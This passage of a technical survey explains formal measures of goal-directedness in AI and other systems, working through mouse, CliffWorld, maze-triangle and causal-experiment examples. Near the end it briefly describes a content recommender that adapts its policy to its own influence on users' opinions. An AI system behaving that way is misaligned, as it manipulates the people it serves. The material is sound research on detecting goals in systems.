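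An observer who doesn't know the utility function can search for one. Unknown-utility MEG is the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as those a neural network can represent. To estimate it, the algorithm adjusts the utility function as well as β. The search may not find the best function in a class that flexible, so in general it gives a lower bound on unknown-utility MEG.

The method adapts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. It builds on Brian Ziebart's version, which fixes β at 1 and lets the size of the utilities play the same role. When the utility function is already given, this makes the score depend on the function's scale. For a mouse that always takes the cheese, doubling both utilities would reduce the average surprise from 0.13 nats to 0.018, so the mouse would appear more goal-directed. For a mouse that takes the cheese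 80% of the time, doubling them would lower the score from 0.17 to −0.12, which is worse than chance.

### Four properties

MEG avoids this because β adjusts. If the utilities double, the best-fitting β halves and the predictions stay the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the score either. Nor does multiplying the utilities by a negative number, so a mouse that reliably avoids cheese scores as high as one that reliably finds it.

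The score lies between zero and the sum of ln n over the decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. It can't be negative because the uniformly random policy is always one of the models. The upper bound is 0.69 for the mouse and 13.9 for ten choices among four moves, and a policy reaches it if it is the only optimal one. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they give more chances to observe evidence of a goal, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the task.

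A system scores zero for any utility function whose value it can't affect. If the mouse can't change the weather, all policies have the same expected utility for sunshine, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. That policy is also the baseline, so modeling the mouse as seeking sunshine predicts its behavior no better than the baseline does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test this property with variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid has no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. They acknowledge that MEG is zero here, but object that zero is also the highest possible score, so all behaviors come out as equally goal-directed. The objection is fair if MEG is supposed to detect desire, but MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence, and no movement in a grid without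 cheese is evidence about whether the mouse is seeking cheese. In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result might depend on what counts as affecting the utility. MEG is zero here too if falling in has the same utility from either side, because the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility.

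The last property concerns instrumental goals, which a system pursues for the sake of something else. Suppose a mouse gathers seeds on Monday, and its actions affect its health on Friday only through the size of Monday's store. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse is then at least as goal-directed toward the size of the store as toward its health. For any utility function over Friday's health, an observer can assign each possible store size the average utility it leads to. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both produce the same model policies and the same predictions. The measure uses the maximum over utility functions, so other functions over store size can raise the score but not lower it.

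An intermediate goal such as the store is called a pseudo-terminal goal, because behavior alone doesn't reveal whether the mouse wants it for its own sake. An observer who suspects a long-term goal can therefore test for the intermediate one without waiting for the later result. This works only if the intermediate variable blocks every connection between the decision and the later result. The mouse's final position in the cheese example doesn't do this, because the location of the cheese affects both which way the mouse turns and whether that turn leads to the cheese.

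### Why the score depends only on expected utility

The algorithm relies on an equation for how quickly the prediction improves as β rises:

rate of improvement = E_π[U] − E_β[U]

The first term is the expected utility of the observed policy, and the second is that of the soft-optimal policy. MacDermott and colleagues use this equation to find β. A short derivation from it also gives a consequence that they don't draw.

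At β = 0 the model is the baseline, so the improvement is zero. Adding up the rate from 0 to β gives

improvement at β = β × u − ∫₀^β E_b[U] db

where u is the expected utility of the observed policy. The integral involves only the soft-optimal policies, so it is the same whichever system the observer is watching. Known-utility MEG is the highest value of the whole expression. Within one environment, and for one utility function, it therefore depends on the observed policy only through u. For the mouse, the expression is 0.69 × 0.6 − 0.22, which gives 0.19 again.

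A second mouse might always get the cheese when the cheese is on the right, but turn the correct way only 60 percent of the time when it is on the left. Like the first mouse, it succeeds 80 percent of the time overall, so it also scores 0.19. An observer who knew about the difference between the sides could predict its turns 0.36 nats better than chance, but the score misses that difference because it assumes the mouse pursues the cheese with the same competence on both sides. A mouse that ignores the cheese and always turns right scores zero, although its behavior is perfectly predictable.

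So known-utility MEG, although defined in terms of prediction, measures results. It equals the amount of randomness that a policy must give up to do as well as the observed one, or equivalently, the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from random behavior that achieves the same expected utility. This is almost Garrabrant's measure with the two distributions swapped and random action as the default. The main difference is that Garrabrant allowed any distribution over outcomes, whereas MEG considers only those that some policy of the system could produce.

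Unlike expected utility, MEG accounts for how hard it would be to succeed by acting at random. If the mouse had ten exits and found the cheese 80 percent of the time, its expected utility would still be 0.6, but its MEG would be 1.36 nats instead of 0.19.

MEG also differs from optimization power because it compares a system with a random version of itself, not with its absence. A bottle cap makes a large difference to the water in a rucksack, but its MEG is zero because it has only one "action". When the utility function is unknown, MEG depends on more than one average. A utility function that depends on both the mouse's final position and the cheese's location could fit the second mouse's better performance on the right. Unknown-utility MEG would then differ between the two mice, at 0.36 and 0.19.

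### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30 percent chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The agent receives 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For unknown-utility MEG, a small neural network assigned a utility to each square.

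One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region along the top row and down the last column, and scored a policy optimal for the goal at each size.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG falls by about half as the goal grows, though it rises slightly at the end. All four policies are optimal, but more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. Unknown-utility MEG hardly changes. The agent heads for the nearest squares of a large goal, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

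In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. The unknown-utility score is meant to be a maximum over a class of functions, so it can't be lower than the score for any function in that class. Either the network couldn't represent the true reward closely enough, or the search missed the best function. The unknown-utility figures are therefore best read as lower bounds.

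The other experiment used policies that were less than optimal. The agent took a random action with probability ε and the optimal action otherwise.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

MacDermott and colleagues expected both scores to fall toward zero as the agent becomes more random, and they do. The gap in the first row is more surprising, because one random move in ten reduces the known-utility score from 37.8 to 2.4 but the unknown-utility score only from 34.3 to 26.1.

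The paper doesn't discuss this gap, but the derivation suggests an explanation. The slope of MEG against expected utility is β, which is infinite at the optimum, so the first few mistakes lower MEG the most. In the cheese example, a mouse that errs 5 percent of the time scores 29 percent below the maximum. The effect is probably stronger in CliffWorld, because a soft-optimal agent makes its random moves where they lose little reward, while the agent in the experiment was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. Some other policy could therefore earn the same reward while behaving far more randomly, and known-utility MEG measures only how much randomness that policy would have to give up to earn it.

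A flexible utility function doesn't have this problem, because it can describe an agent that doesn't mind the cliff very much. The results are consistent with this explanation. If the agent has four possible moves, its behavior at ε = 0.1 is still about 75 percent as predictable as it would be without random moves, and unknown-utility MEG keeps 76 percent of its value. Rerunning the experiment without the cliff would show how much of the gap the cliff explains.

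The two versions can therefore differ by a factor of ten for the same behavior. If an agent is clearly trying to reach the corner but makes serious mistakes, its known-utility MEG is low and its unknown-utility MEG is high, though the high score may reflect a goal other than the one its designers had in mind.

### Cost and changes of surroundings

CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large environments. The observer must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, because she needs to know what the soft-optimal policies would achieve, and recordings of the system don't show this.

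Later work on language models has used comparisons that take less computation. Everitt, who co-proposed MEG, also worked on *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means no better than random. An agent can therefore get the maximum score on a task that it often fails, which isn't possible with MEG. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead measures how far an agent's choices in a grid diverge from the optimal policy. Both methods avoid the search over β, but the experimenter has to specify the task first, and so can't use them to discover an unknown goal.

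A second limit is that MEG describes behavior only in the situations the system actually encounters. Suppose two agents follow identical rules except at the entrance to a building, where one turns left into a maze and the other turns right into an empty hall. Their scores can be very different, although they would behave the same way in the same room. A goal can also predict behavior well in one setting and fail in another. For example, a mouse that follows anything yellow seems to want cheese when cheese is the only yellow object in the grid, but not when there is also a lemon. MacDermott and colleagues suggested testing systems under interventions to tell such goals apart, but left this to future work.

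MEG is harder to apply when there are other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagined two mice that choose their moves at the same time, each taking the other's decision into account. The causal graph then contains a loop, which MEG's definition does not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could instead treat the second mouse as part of the environment and score only the first. This works if the second mouse has fixed habits, but if it adapts to the first, the model policies would be tested against behavior that the second mouse would have changed in response to them.

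MacDermott and colleagues thought that looking inside a system might eventually solve some of these problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubted it. They trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to tell from the raw weights which task a classifier had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. This result provides little evidence about agents, since the classifiers only sorted points into groups and took no actions.

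### Can some utility function fit any behavior?

An old objection to measures that search for the best-fitting goal is that some goal always fits. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed how to construct such a goal for any policy. The system receives a utility of 1 whenever it takes the action that its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximizes utility perfectly, even if the system only twitches. Shah concluded that describing a system as a utility maximizer does not establish whether it is goal-directed in a worrying sense.

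In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't remove the problem. They split behavior into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns a reward into actions. Many reward-planner pairs produce the same behavior. In one, the planner ignores the reward and just does what the system does. In another, a greedy planner maximizes a reward for doing what the system does, much as in Shah's recipe. In a third, an anti-greedy planner minimizes the negative of that reward.

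A short program can build any of these pairs from the policy. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy, since every explanation has to reproduce it. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a realistic account of a person's biases and desires would be more complicated, and concluded that an observer needs assumptions that no amount of behavior could provide.

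MEG relies on two assumptions of this kind. First, the planner must be soft-optimal, which rules out a planner that ignores the reward. Second, the observer chooses which target variables the utility function may depend on. If these leave out the system's actions, she can't reward the system simply for acting as it does. These assumptions don't rule out the third pair, because MEG does not depend on the sign of the utilities.

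The choice of target variables makes a large difference even for the mouse. Applying the definition to a mouse that always goes to the cheese and to one that always turns right gives these scores:

| What the utility may depend on | Goes to the cheese | Always turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the mouse gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Where the mouse ends up | 0 | 0.69 |
| Where the mouse ends up and where the cheese was | 0.69 | 0.69 |

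The first row matches common sense, but the second reverses it, because the cheese-seeker ends up on each side half the time, just as a random mouse would. In the third row, the objection applies fully again. The mouse's final position shows which way it turned, so a utility function over both variables can reward any rule for turning, and every deterministic mouse gets the maximum. Leaving out the actions is therefore not enough if they can be inferred from the remaining variables.

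An observer can't always solve this by choosing fewer variables. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the targets for a system that follows instructions have to include the instruction, or its behavior will seem aimless, like the cheese-seeker's in the second row. They also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes, because its actions are the text.

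Restricting utility to results at least makes the claim that a system "maximizes something" refutable. *A simple toy coherence theorem* shows this for policies that choose among final states. If a mouse picks cheese over nuts, nuts over seeds and seeds over cheese, no assignment of utilities to the three foods makes all its choices strictly best. If its strict preferences contain no such cycle, the observer can number the foods in order of preference and use those numbers as utilities. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021), who disagreed with Shah about what such arguments show, also described goal-directedness in terms of outcomes, as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely. Shah's twitching system need not fit this description, because it need not favor any outcome.

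The observer still has to choose the outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard asked whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese or only to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it couldn't eat it until later. They concluded that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a more favorable conclusion from the same fact. It argues that attributing a goal is always an interpretation, and that MEG requires the observer to state that interpretation by naming the candidate goals.

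Both points are correct, and the mouse table shows why they are compatible. Each entry is a fact about a mouse and a set of variables that anyone can check, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one row over another. CliffWorld shows something similar about how narrow a goal is. Unknown-utility MEG picks the candidate that predicts best among those it is given, even if that candidate is narrower than the goal the designers rewarded.

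MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as another remedy. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that such a penalty can't identify the true goal by itself, but it can still help determine whether a goal explains a system's behavior better than a plain description of its responses does. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg had built their classifier of agents and devices around that comparison.

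## A triangle moving through a maze: classifying systems as agents or devices

Orseau and colleagues tried their classifier on a yellow triangle in a maze with four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They steered the triangle along various paths and used only the path to calculate the probability that the triangle was an agent heading for a balloon rather than a device. A device is a system that an observer describes directly by how it responds to its inputs.

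### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

An observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal to try, so she averages over all of them. She gives each device d a prior weight w_d and each goal u a prior weight w_u, and the weights in each class add up to 1. The two classes then assign these probabilities to the triangle's actions, given what it encountered:

M_device = Σ w_d × P(actions | device d)

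M_agent = Σ w_u × P(actions | agent with goal u)

If she considers agents and devices equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Even a good description assigns a tiny probability to a long path, so Orseau and colleagues report negative log-likelihoods, which measure total surprise in nats. The description with the lower value is favored, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

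**Devices.** A device in the maze responds only to its last move and to the square in front of it, which may be a wall, empty or one of the four balloons. That makes 24 contexts. A deterministic device has a fixed move for each, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, or about 280 trillion. The observer learns the rule as she watches. In any context, she expects a given move with probability

(times the triangle has made that move in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4)

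On the first visit to a context, every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move on each visit, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A triangle that runs around a block of four squares for 25 steps visits four contexts about six times each, and its total surprise is about 18 nats. If every move kept a probability of 1/4, the total would be 34.7 nats.

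**Agents.** For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves from every square. They modeled an agent as ε-greedy, which means that it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. If exactly one of the four moves is best at each step, and the triangle makes it k times in T steps, the result is

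P(actions | goal u) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Ten perfect moves cost 2.4 nats, against 13.9 for random guessing. With two mistakes among the ten, the cost is 8.4. The prior over goals gives each balloon a weight of 1/4, so not knowing which balloon is the target adds at most ln 4, or 1.4 nats.

Unlike MEG's soft-optimal agents, an ε-greedy agent is as likely to make an expensive mistake as a cheap one.

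### The runs

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Toward one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds are nearly 300 million to one that the circling triangle is a device, and about 900 to one that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent. The second figure is smaller because a rule such as "keep going while the way is clear" also explains much of a direct route.

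The triangle takes 30 more steps than it needs to reach the blue balloon, yet the agent description is still favored by 11.49 nats. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching that balloon, which makes up for the extra steps. A rule that looks only one square ahead is unlikely to lead the triangle to it.

The observer gives random movement a 92 percent probability of coming from a device, but both of her descriptions predict it worse than random guessing, which would give a surprise of 138.6 nats. She has assumed that every path comes from one of her two classes, so the percentages only compare how well the two fit. To find out whether either fits well, she has to check the surprise itself.

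Orseau and colleagues also ran a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall. The negative log-likelihood of its path is 20.09 nats under the device hypothesis and 45.55 under the agent hypothesis. The difference is 25.46, but the same table lists it as 17.24. With either value, the odds that the triangle is a device are many millions to one.

The classifier's only candidate goals were the four balloons, so it never tested whether the wall-follower had the goal of avoiding walls. It would probably have rejected that goal anyway, because nearly every move in open space avoids the walls equally well, so the goal hardly narrows down what the triangle will do next. But the short list matters in other cases, such as a triangle that patrols between two corners. That triangle could be as purposeful as one that heads for a balloon, but no goal on the list would fit it.

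### Changing goals on the way

People often change their minds partway through a journey, but under the formula above, a triangle that does so looks like an agent making many mistakes. The agent description of the path that switches balloons then takes 92.14 nats, nearly 28 more than the device description, so the device description is the better one.

The 30.30 in the table comes from a switching prior, which lets the modeled agent change its goal. At step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. The observer updates the weight of each goal by

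new weight = [t/(t + 1)] × posterior weight + [1/(t + 1)] × starting weight

Switches become less likely as time passes, so allowing for them adds little to the negative log-likelihood when none occur. The probability of never switching is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(t + 1) after t steps, which adds at most 4.6 nats for a 100-step path. Each actual switch adds roughly ln(t + 1) plus the log of the number of alternatives. For technical reasons, Orseau and colleagues replaced the average over all values of ε with an average over 50 evenly spaced values in this run.

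The observer can also follow the weights as the triangle moves. After the triangle changes course, several balloons remain plausible goals, and she becomes sure it is heading for the green one only when it enters the middle corridor.

The switching prior improves the agent's score by 62 nats and reverses the classification. The observer now counts a system that switches goals as an agent, though the path is the same. If the prior gave switching a high enough probability, she could explain almost any path as a series of abandoned goals, so the classification depends on switches being rare.

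### Why AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent

The classifier does not detect planning, even though the agents in the maze plan and the devices only react, because the observer never examines the triangle's internal workings. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. The full program searches through possible continuations, but its policy network plays at a high level without search, turning the current position directly into probabilities for the next move.

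A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter and rules out most legal moves, so the network counts as agent-like even though it only reacts. The thermostat is a borderline case because the descriptions "heat when cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short.

The maze has the same asymmetry on a small scale. Specifying one of the deterministic devices in full takes 48 bits, while naming one of four balloons takes 2. But the shorter description helps an observer only if she can work out which moves it implies. A computer can find the best moves exactly in the maze, but nobody can do this for Go on a full-sized board. Someone who knows only that the network plays to win still has to be a good player to predict its moves.

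### The planner among the devices

Hand-picked rules and goals can reflect the observer's prejudices. To avoid this, she could include every device that a computer program can describe and weight each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the program in bits. Ray Solomonoff proposed this universal prior for prediction in general. If a program of length ℓ predicts the system well, the mixture predicts it almost as well, with at most ℓ bits of extra surprise in total, however long she watches.

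This creates the deepest difficulty for the classifier. One of the programs is a planner, which reads a description of a goal and outputs the best actions for it. If the planner takes c bits, then for every agent whose goal takes ℓ(u) bits there is a device of c + ℓ(u) bits that behaves identically. Adding these devices up gives

M_device ≥ 2^−c × M_agent

So the agent description can never lead by more than c bits, even if the system pursues its goal flawlessly for a century.

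The bound can still allow a confident verdict. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the odds in favor of an agent can reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one. But c, and therefore the maximum odds, depends on the programming language rather than the system. In a language with a built-in planning command that takes 5 bits, the odds can never exceed 32 to one, so no behavior could make the system more than 97 percent likely to be an agent.

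A similar bound holds in the other direction if goals may depend on the whole history of inputs and outputs, as the general version of the classifier allows. Shah's recipe then turns any deterministic device into an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. This adds another constant and a small term for the unknown ε to the bound. Armstrong and Mindermann relied on the same kind of short translation between explanations.

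### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which penalizes programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analyzed a variant that gives a program of length ℓ and running time t the weight

2^−ℓ / t

A planner that runs for a million steps then receives a penalty of 20 bits on top of its length. The agent description does not receive this penalty, so its maximum possible advantage is no longer fixed.

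How much this helps depends on how hard the planning is. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. A planner that checks every sequence of n moves, with four options each time, needs about 4ⁿ steps, so its penalty grows by 2 bits for every move it looks ahead. In a maze, a faster method works backward from the balloon and visits each square a limited number of times. The penalty for describing a planner as a device therefore stays fairly small in the kind of world the experiments used.

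The speed prior also causes the opposite problem, because it penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize agents for planning time. An observer could therefore redescribe a slow device as an agent whose goal is to act as the device does, and the agent description would get more weight. Orseau and colleagues propose doubling the penalty for goal length, so that a goal of length ℓ(u) gets a weight of 2^−2ℓ(u) instead of 2^−ℓ(u). If a device takes 50 bits to describe, a goal that merely copies it also takes about 50 bits, and its penalty is now about 100 bits. The device description then gets more weight unless the device needs more than about 2⁵⁰ steps to run. For a 10-bit goal, the penalty rises by only 10 bits.

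They offer the factor of two as an example, and the theory gives no reason to prefer that value. It also penalizes systems whose goals really are complicated. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to state is penalized by an extra 1,000 bits, whether or not someone made it up to fit the behavior. Penalizing agents for their planning time instead would bring back the original problem, because an agent and the matching planner would again differ by little more than the planner's length.

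Neither prior is practical. The universal prior cannot be computed, and Filan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute theirs in polynomial time. But comparing the two clarifies Dennett's argument with Nozick about the Martians. An observer with unlimited computing power saves at most c bits by thinking in terms of goals, whereas one with limited computing power can save much more. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and suggest that a prior could reflect the observer's computing limits and background knowledge.

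### Interpreting a system as a believer

The agents in the maze knew where everything was, but Dennett's intentional stance also ascribes beliefs that may be wrong. To account for such beliefs, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's inner workings are consistent with some set of beliefs and goals, instead of comparing predictions.

A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the true state of the world. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose internal states, inputs and outputs they know. They interpret it as solving a POMDP if they can assign a belief to each internal state so that two conditions hold. First, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new belief must be the old one updated by Bayes' rule. Second, the machine's output must always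 be the best action given its current belief and the POMDP's rewards.

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as its confidence that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. It chooses action 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0. The machine chooses action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. It then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's number does change to 0.25.

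These conditions concern only the machine, so the hidden state and the rewards don't have to exist. A machine can reason consistently about a world quite unlike its own. But the definition excludes anything that only approximates Bayes' rule, and an observer must know the machine's internal states to apply it.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to judging systems by behavior alone. They pair a policy with an imagined environment that sometimes sends a success signal the system can't observe. If the policy maximizes the chance of at least one success, they allow an observer to attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

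The beliefs an observer attributes to a system can be surprising. Suppose a system's first move has a 90 percent chance of succeeding and leading to room X, where action A would bring another success. Otherwise the system enters room Y, where only action B brings success, and it can't tell the rooms apart. If it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B, because in room X it has already succeeded. An observer can describe it as certain that it is in Y, although she would give X a 90 percent chance herself. Or she can attribute her own odds to it and assume that it cares only about the first success. Both descriptions fit the same behavior, so the beliefs she attributes depend on the goal she attributes.

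They also prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some goal and environment. The proof uses an environment in which the system permanently loses its chance of success if it ever departs from the policy. A policy that chooses at random can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. This second result can fail when memory is limited. For example, a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit may do best by choosing at random whether to turn off.

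McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, hopes to recognize agents by their behavior. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) go further and question whether behavior can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

The theorem does defeat any test based only on whether some goal fits the system's behavior. The wall-follower is deterministic, so there is an imaginary world in which turning at walls is the one right thing to do. But Orseau and colleagues also penalize long descriptions, and the description of a world that punishes every departure from a rule has to contain the rule, so it will rarely be shorter than the rule itself. The theorem therefore challenges their method only to the extent that the penalties are arbitrary, and the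 universal-prior problem shows that they partly are. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework cannot rank attributions, and suspect that the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and computation.

The classifier also uses a single path through a maze where the balloons never move, so no choice of prior lets it establish whether the triangle would have changed course if a balloon had been somewhere else. *Discovering Agents* gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe, but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

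## A rock, a thermostat and a mouse on ice: finding agents by causal experiment

A rock of the right size can reduce the flow of water through a pipe as much as a plumber with a valve can. An observer who measures only the flow can't tell the two apart, but if she fits a wider pipe, only the plumber will respond, by closing the valve further. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

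The full paper, *Discovering Agents*, notes another advantage of the causal test over Orseau and colleagues' classifier, besides not mistaking the rock for an agent: it works even when a system has only two options. The classifier has little evidence to use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because stating a goal that explains the choice is never much shorter than stating the choice itself.

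### The mouse on ice

A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and tries to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse can't tell where the cheese is before moving.

If the mouse tries to go right, it can succeed in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip to the left and find it there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance of success is 0.70, against 0.30 if it tries to go left. The better direction depends on both the ice and the cheese:

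| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Suppose an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn of the change. A cheese-seeking mouse should switch to the left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right. The change has to be large enough to make left the better choice. If the probability fell only to 0.6, going right would still succeed more often (0.55 versus 0.45), and both mice would keep going right.

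The mouse also needs a chance to learn. In *Discovering Agents*, a hypothetical experimenter puts the mouse on the ice many times and keeps the new arrangement in place throughout. If she moved the cheese for only one round after the mouse had settled on a policy, even a mouse that wanted the cheese would go the wrong way.

### Object-level and mechanism variables

Kenton and colleagues separate what happens in a round from the rules that govern it. The object-level variables are the direction the mouse chooses, the square where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the direction is the mouse's policy, the one for the final square is the slipperiness of the ice, and the one for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on each side.

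Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, making the ice more slippery doesn't move the cheese. But it can change the mouse's policy, so an agent appears in the graph as an arrow from one mechanism to another.

An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows where such an arrow comes from, using a gambler who plays a slot machine twice. His policy in the second round depends on which arm he pulled in the first and how much it paid, and that payment depended on the machine's payout rate. If an observer leaves the first round out of her model, an arrow runs from the payout rate to his policy.

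### Three algorithms

The first algorithm tests for an arrow from one variable to another by holding all the others fixed, changing the first variable and checking whether the second responds. It repeats this for every pair of variables, including the mechanisms. In the mouse example, it finds that the slipperiness of the ice and the distribution of the cheese both affect the mouse's policy.

These arrows don't show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just wants to be on a particular square. The algorithm therefore runs two more tests on each arrow between mechanisms. In the first, the variable at the arrow's source no longer affects anything else. In the second, the system's own action no longer affects anything. The algorithm labels the arrow "terminal" if the policy still responds in the first test but not in the second.

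If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from the ice therefore isn't terminal, and the mouse's position matters only as a means to the cheese. Nothing else in the model depends on getting the cheese, so the arrow from the cheese distribution passes the first test. In the second test, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it turns. Its policy then stops responding to the cheese distribution, which suggests that it had been responding because of what its move could achieve.

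The second algorithm uses these labels to identify agents. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The algorithm outputs a game graph, a causal graph that marks the decisions and utilities and shows which agent each belongs to. The third algorithm works backward from a game graph. It determines which mechanisms would matter to someone choosing the best policy, and draws an arrow from each to that policy.

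*Discovering Agents* applies the method to a proposal to reward content recommenders for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how content affects opinions changes the predictions, which in turn change the recommender's policy. The recommender then adapts to its own influence on people, which the proposal's original causal graph didn't show.

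### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem says that if a system is a game meeting five assumptions, the first two algorithms recover its game graph exactly:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents, with at least one of each.
- Every agent chooses the best policy in every situation, including after the experimenter's changes.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policies without a reason.
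- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in whatever way she likes.

Two more theorems show that converting a game graph into a mechanism graph and back returns the original, and give the conditions for the reverse. Converting a mechanism graph into a game graph and back returns the original only if the mechanism graph came from a game of this kind and every mechanism that responds to another also receives a terminal arrow.

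The fourth assumption rules out false positives by supposing that only a decision could pass the test, so the theorem can't establish that whatever passes is an agent in the ordinary sense. The second assumption is strict enough to exclude a mouse that takes the better direction only 80 percent of the time, although the first algorithm could still detect the change in how often that mouse goes each way.

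The first assumption fails in some realistic cases. When a robot assists a person and both have the same utility, the second algorithm treats them as a single agent. It also misses an agent that can benefit from its choices only through another agent's response to its policy.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room but leaves the thermostat connected, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. So the thermostat isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the alteration, so *Discovering Agents* classifies the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

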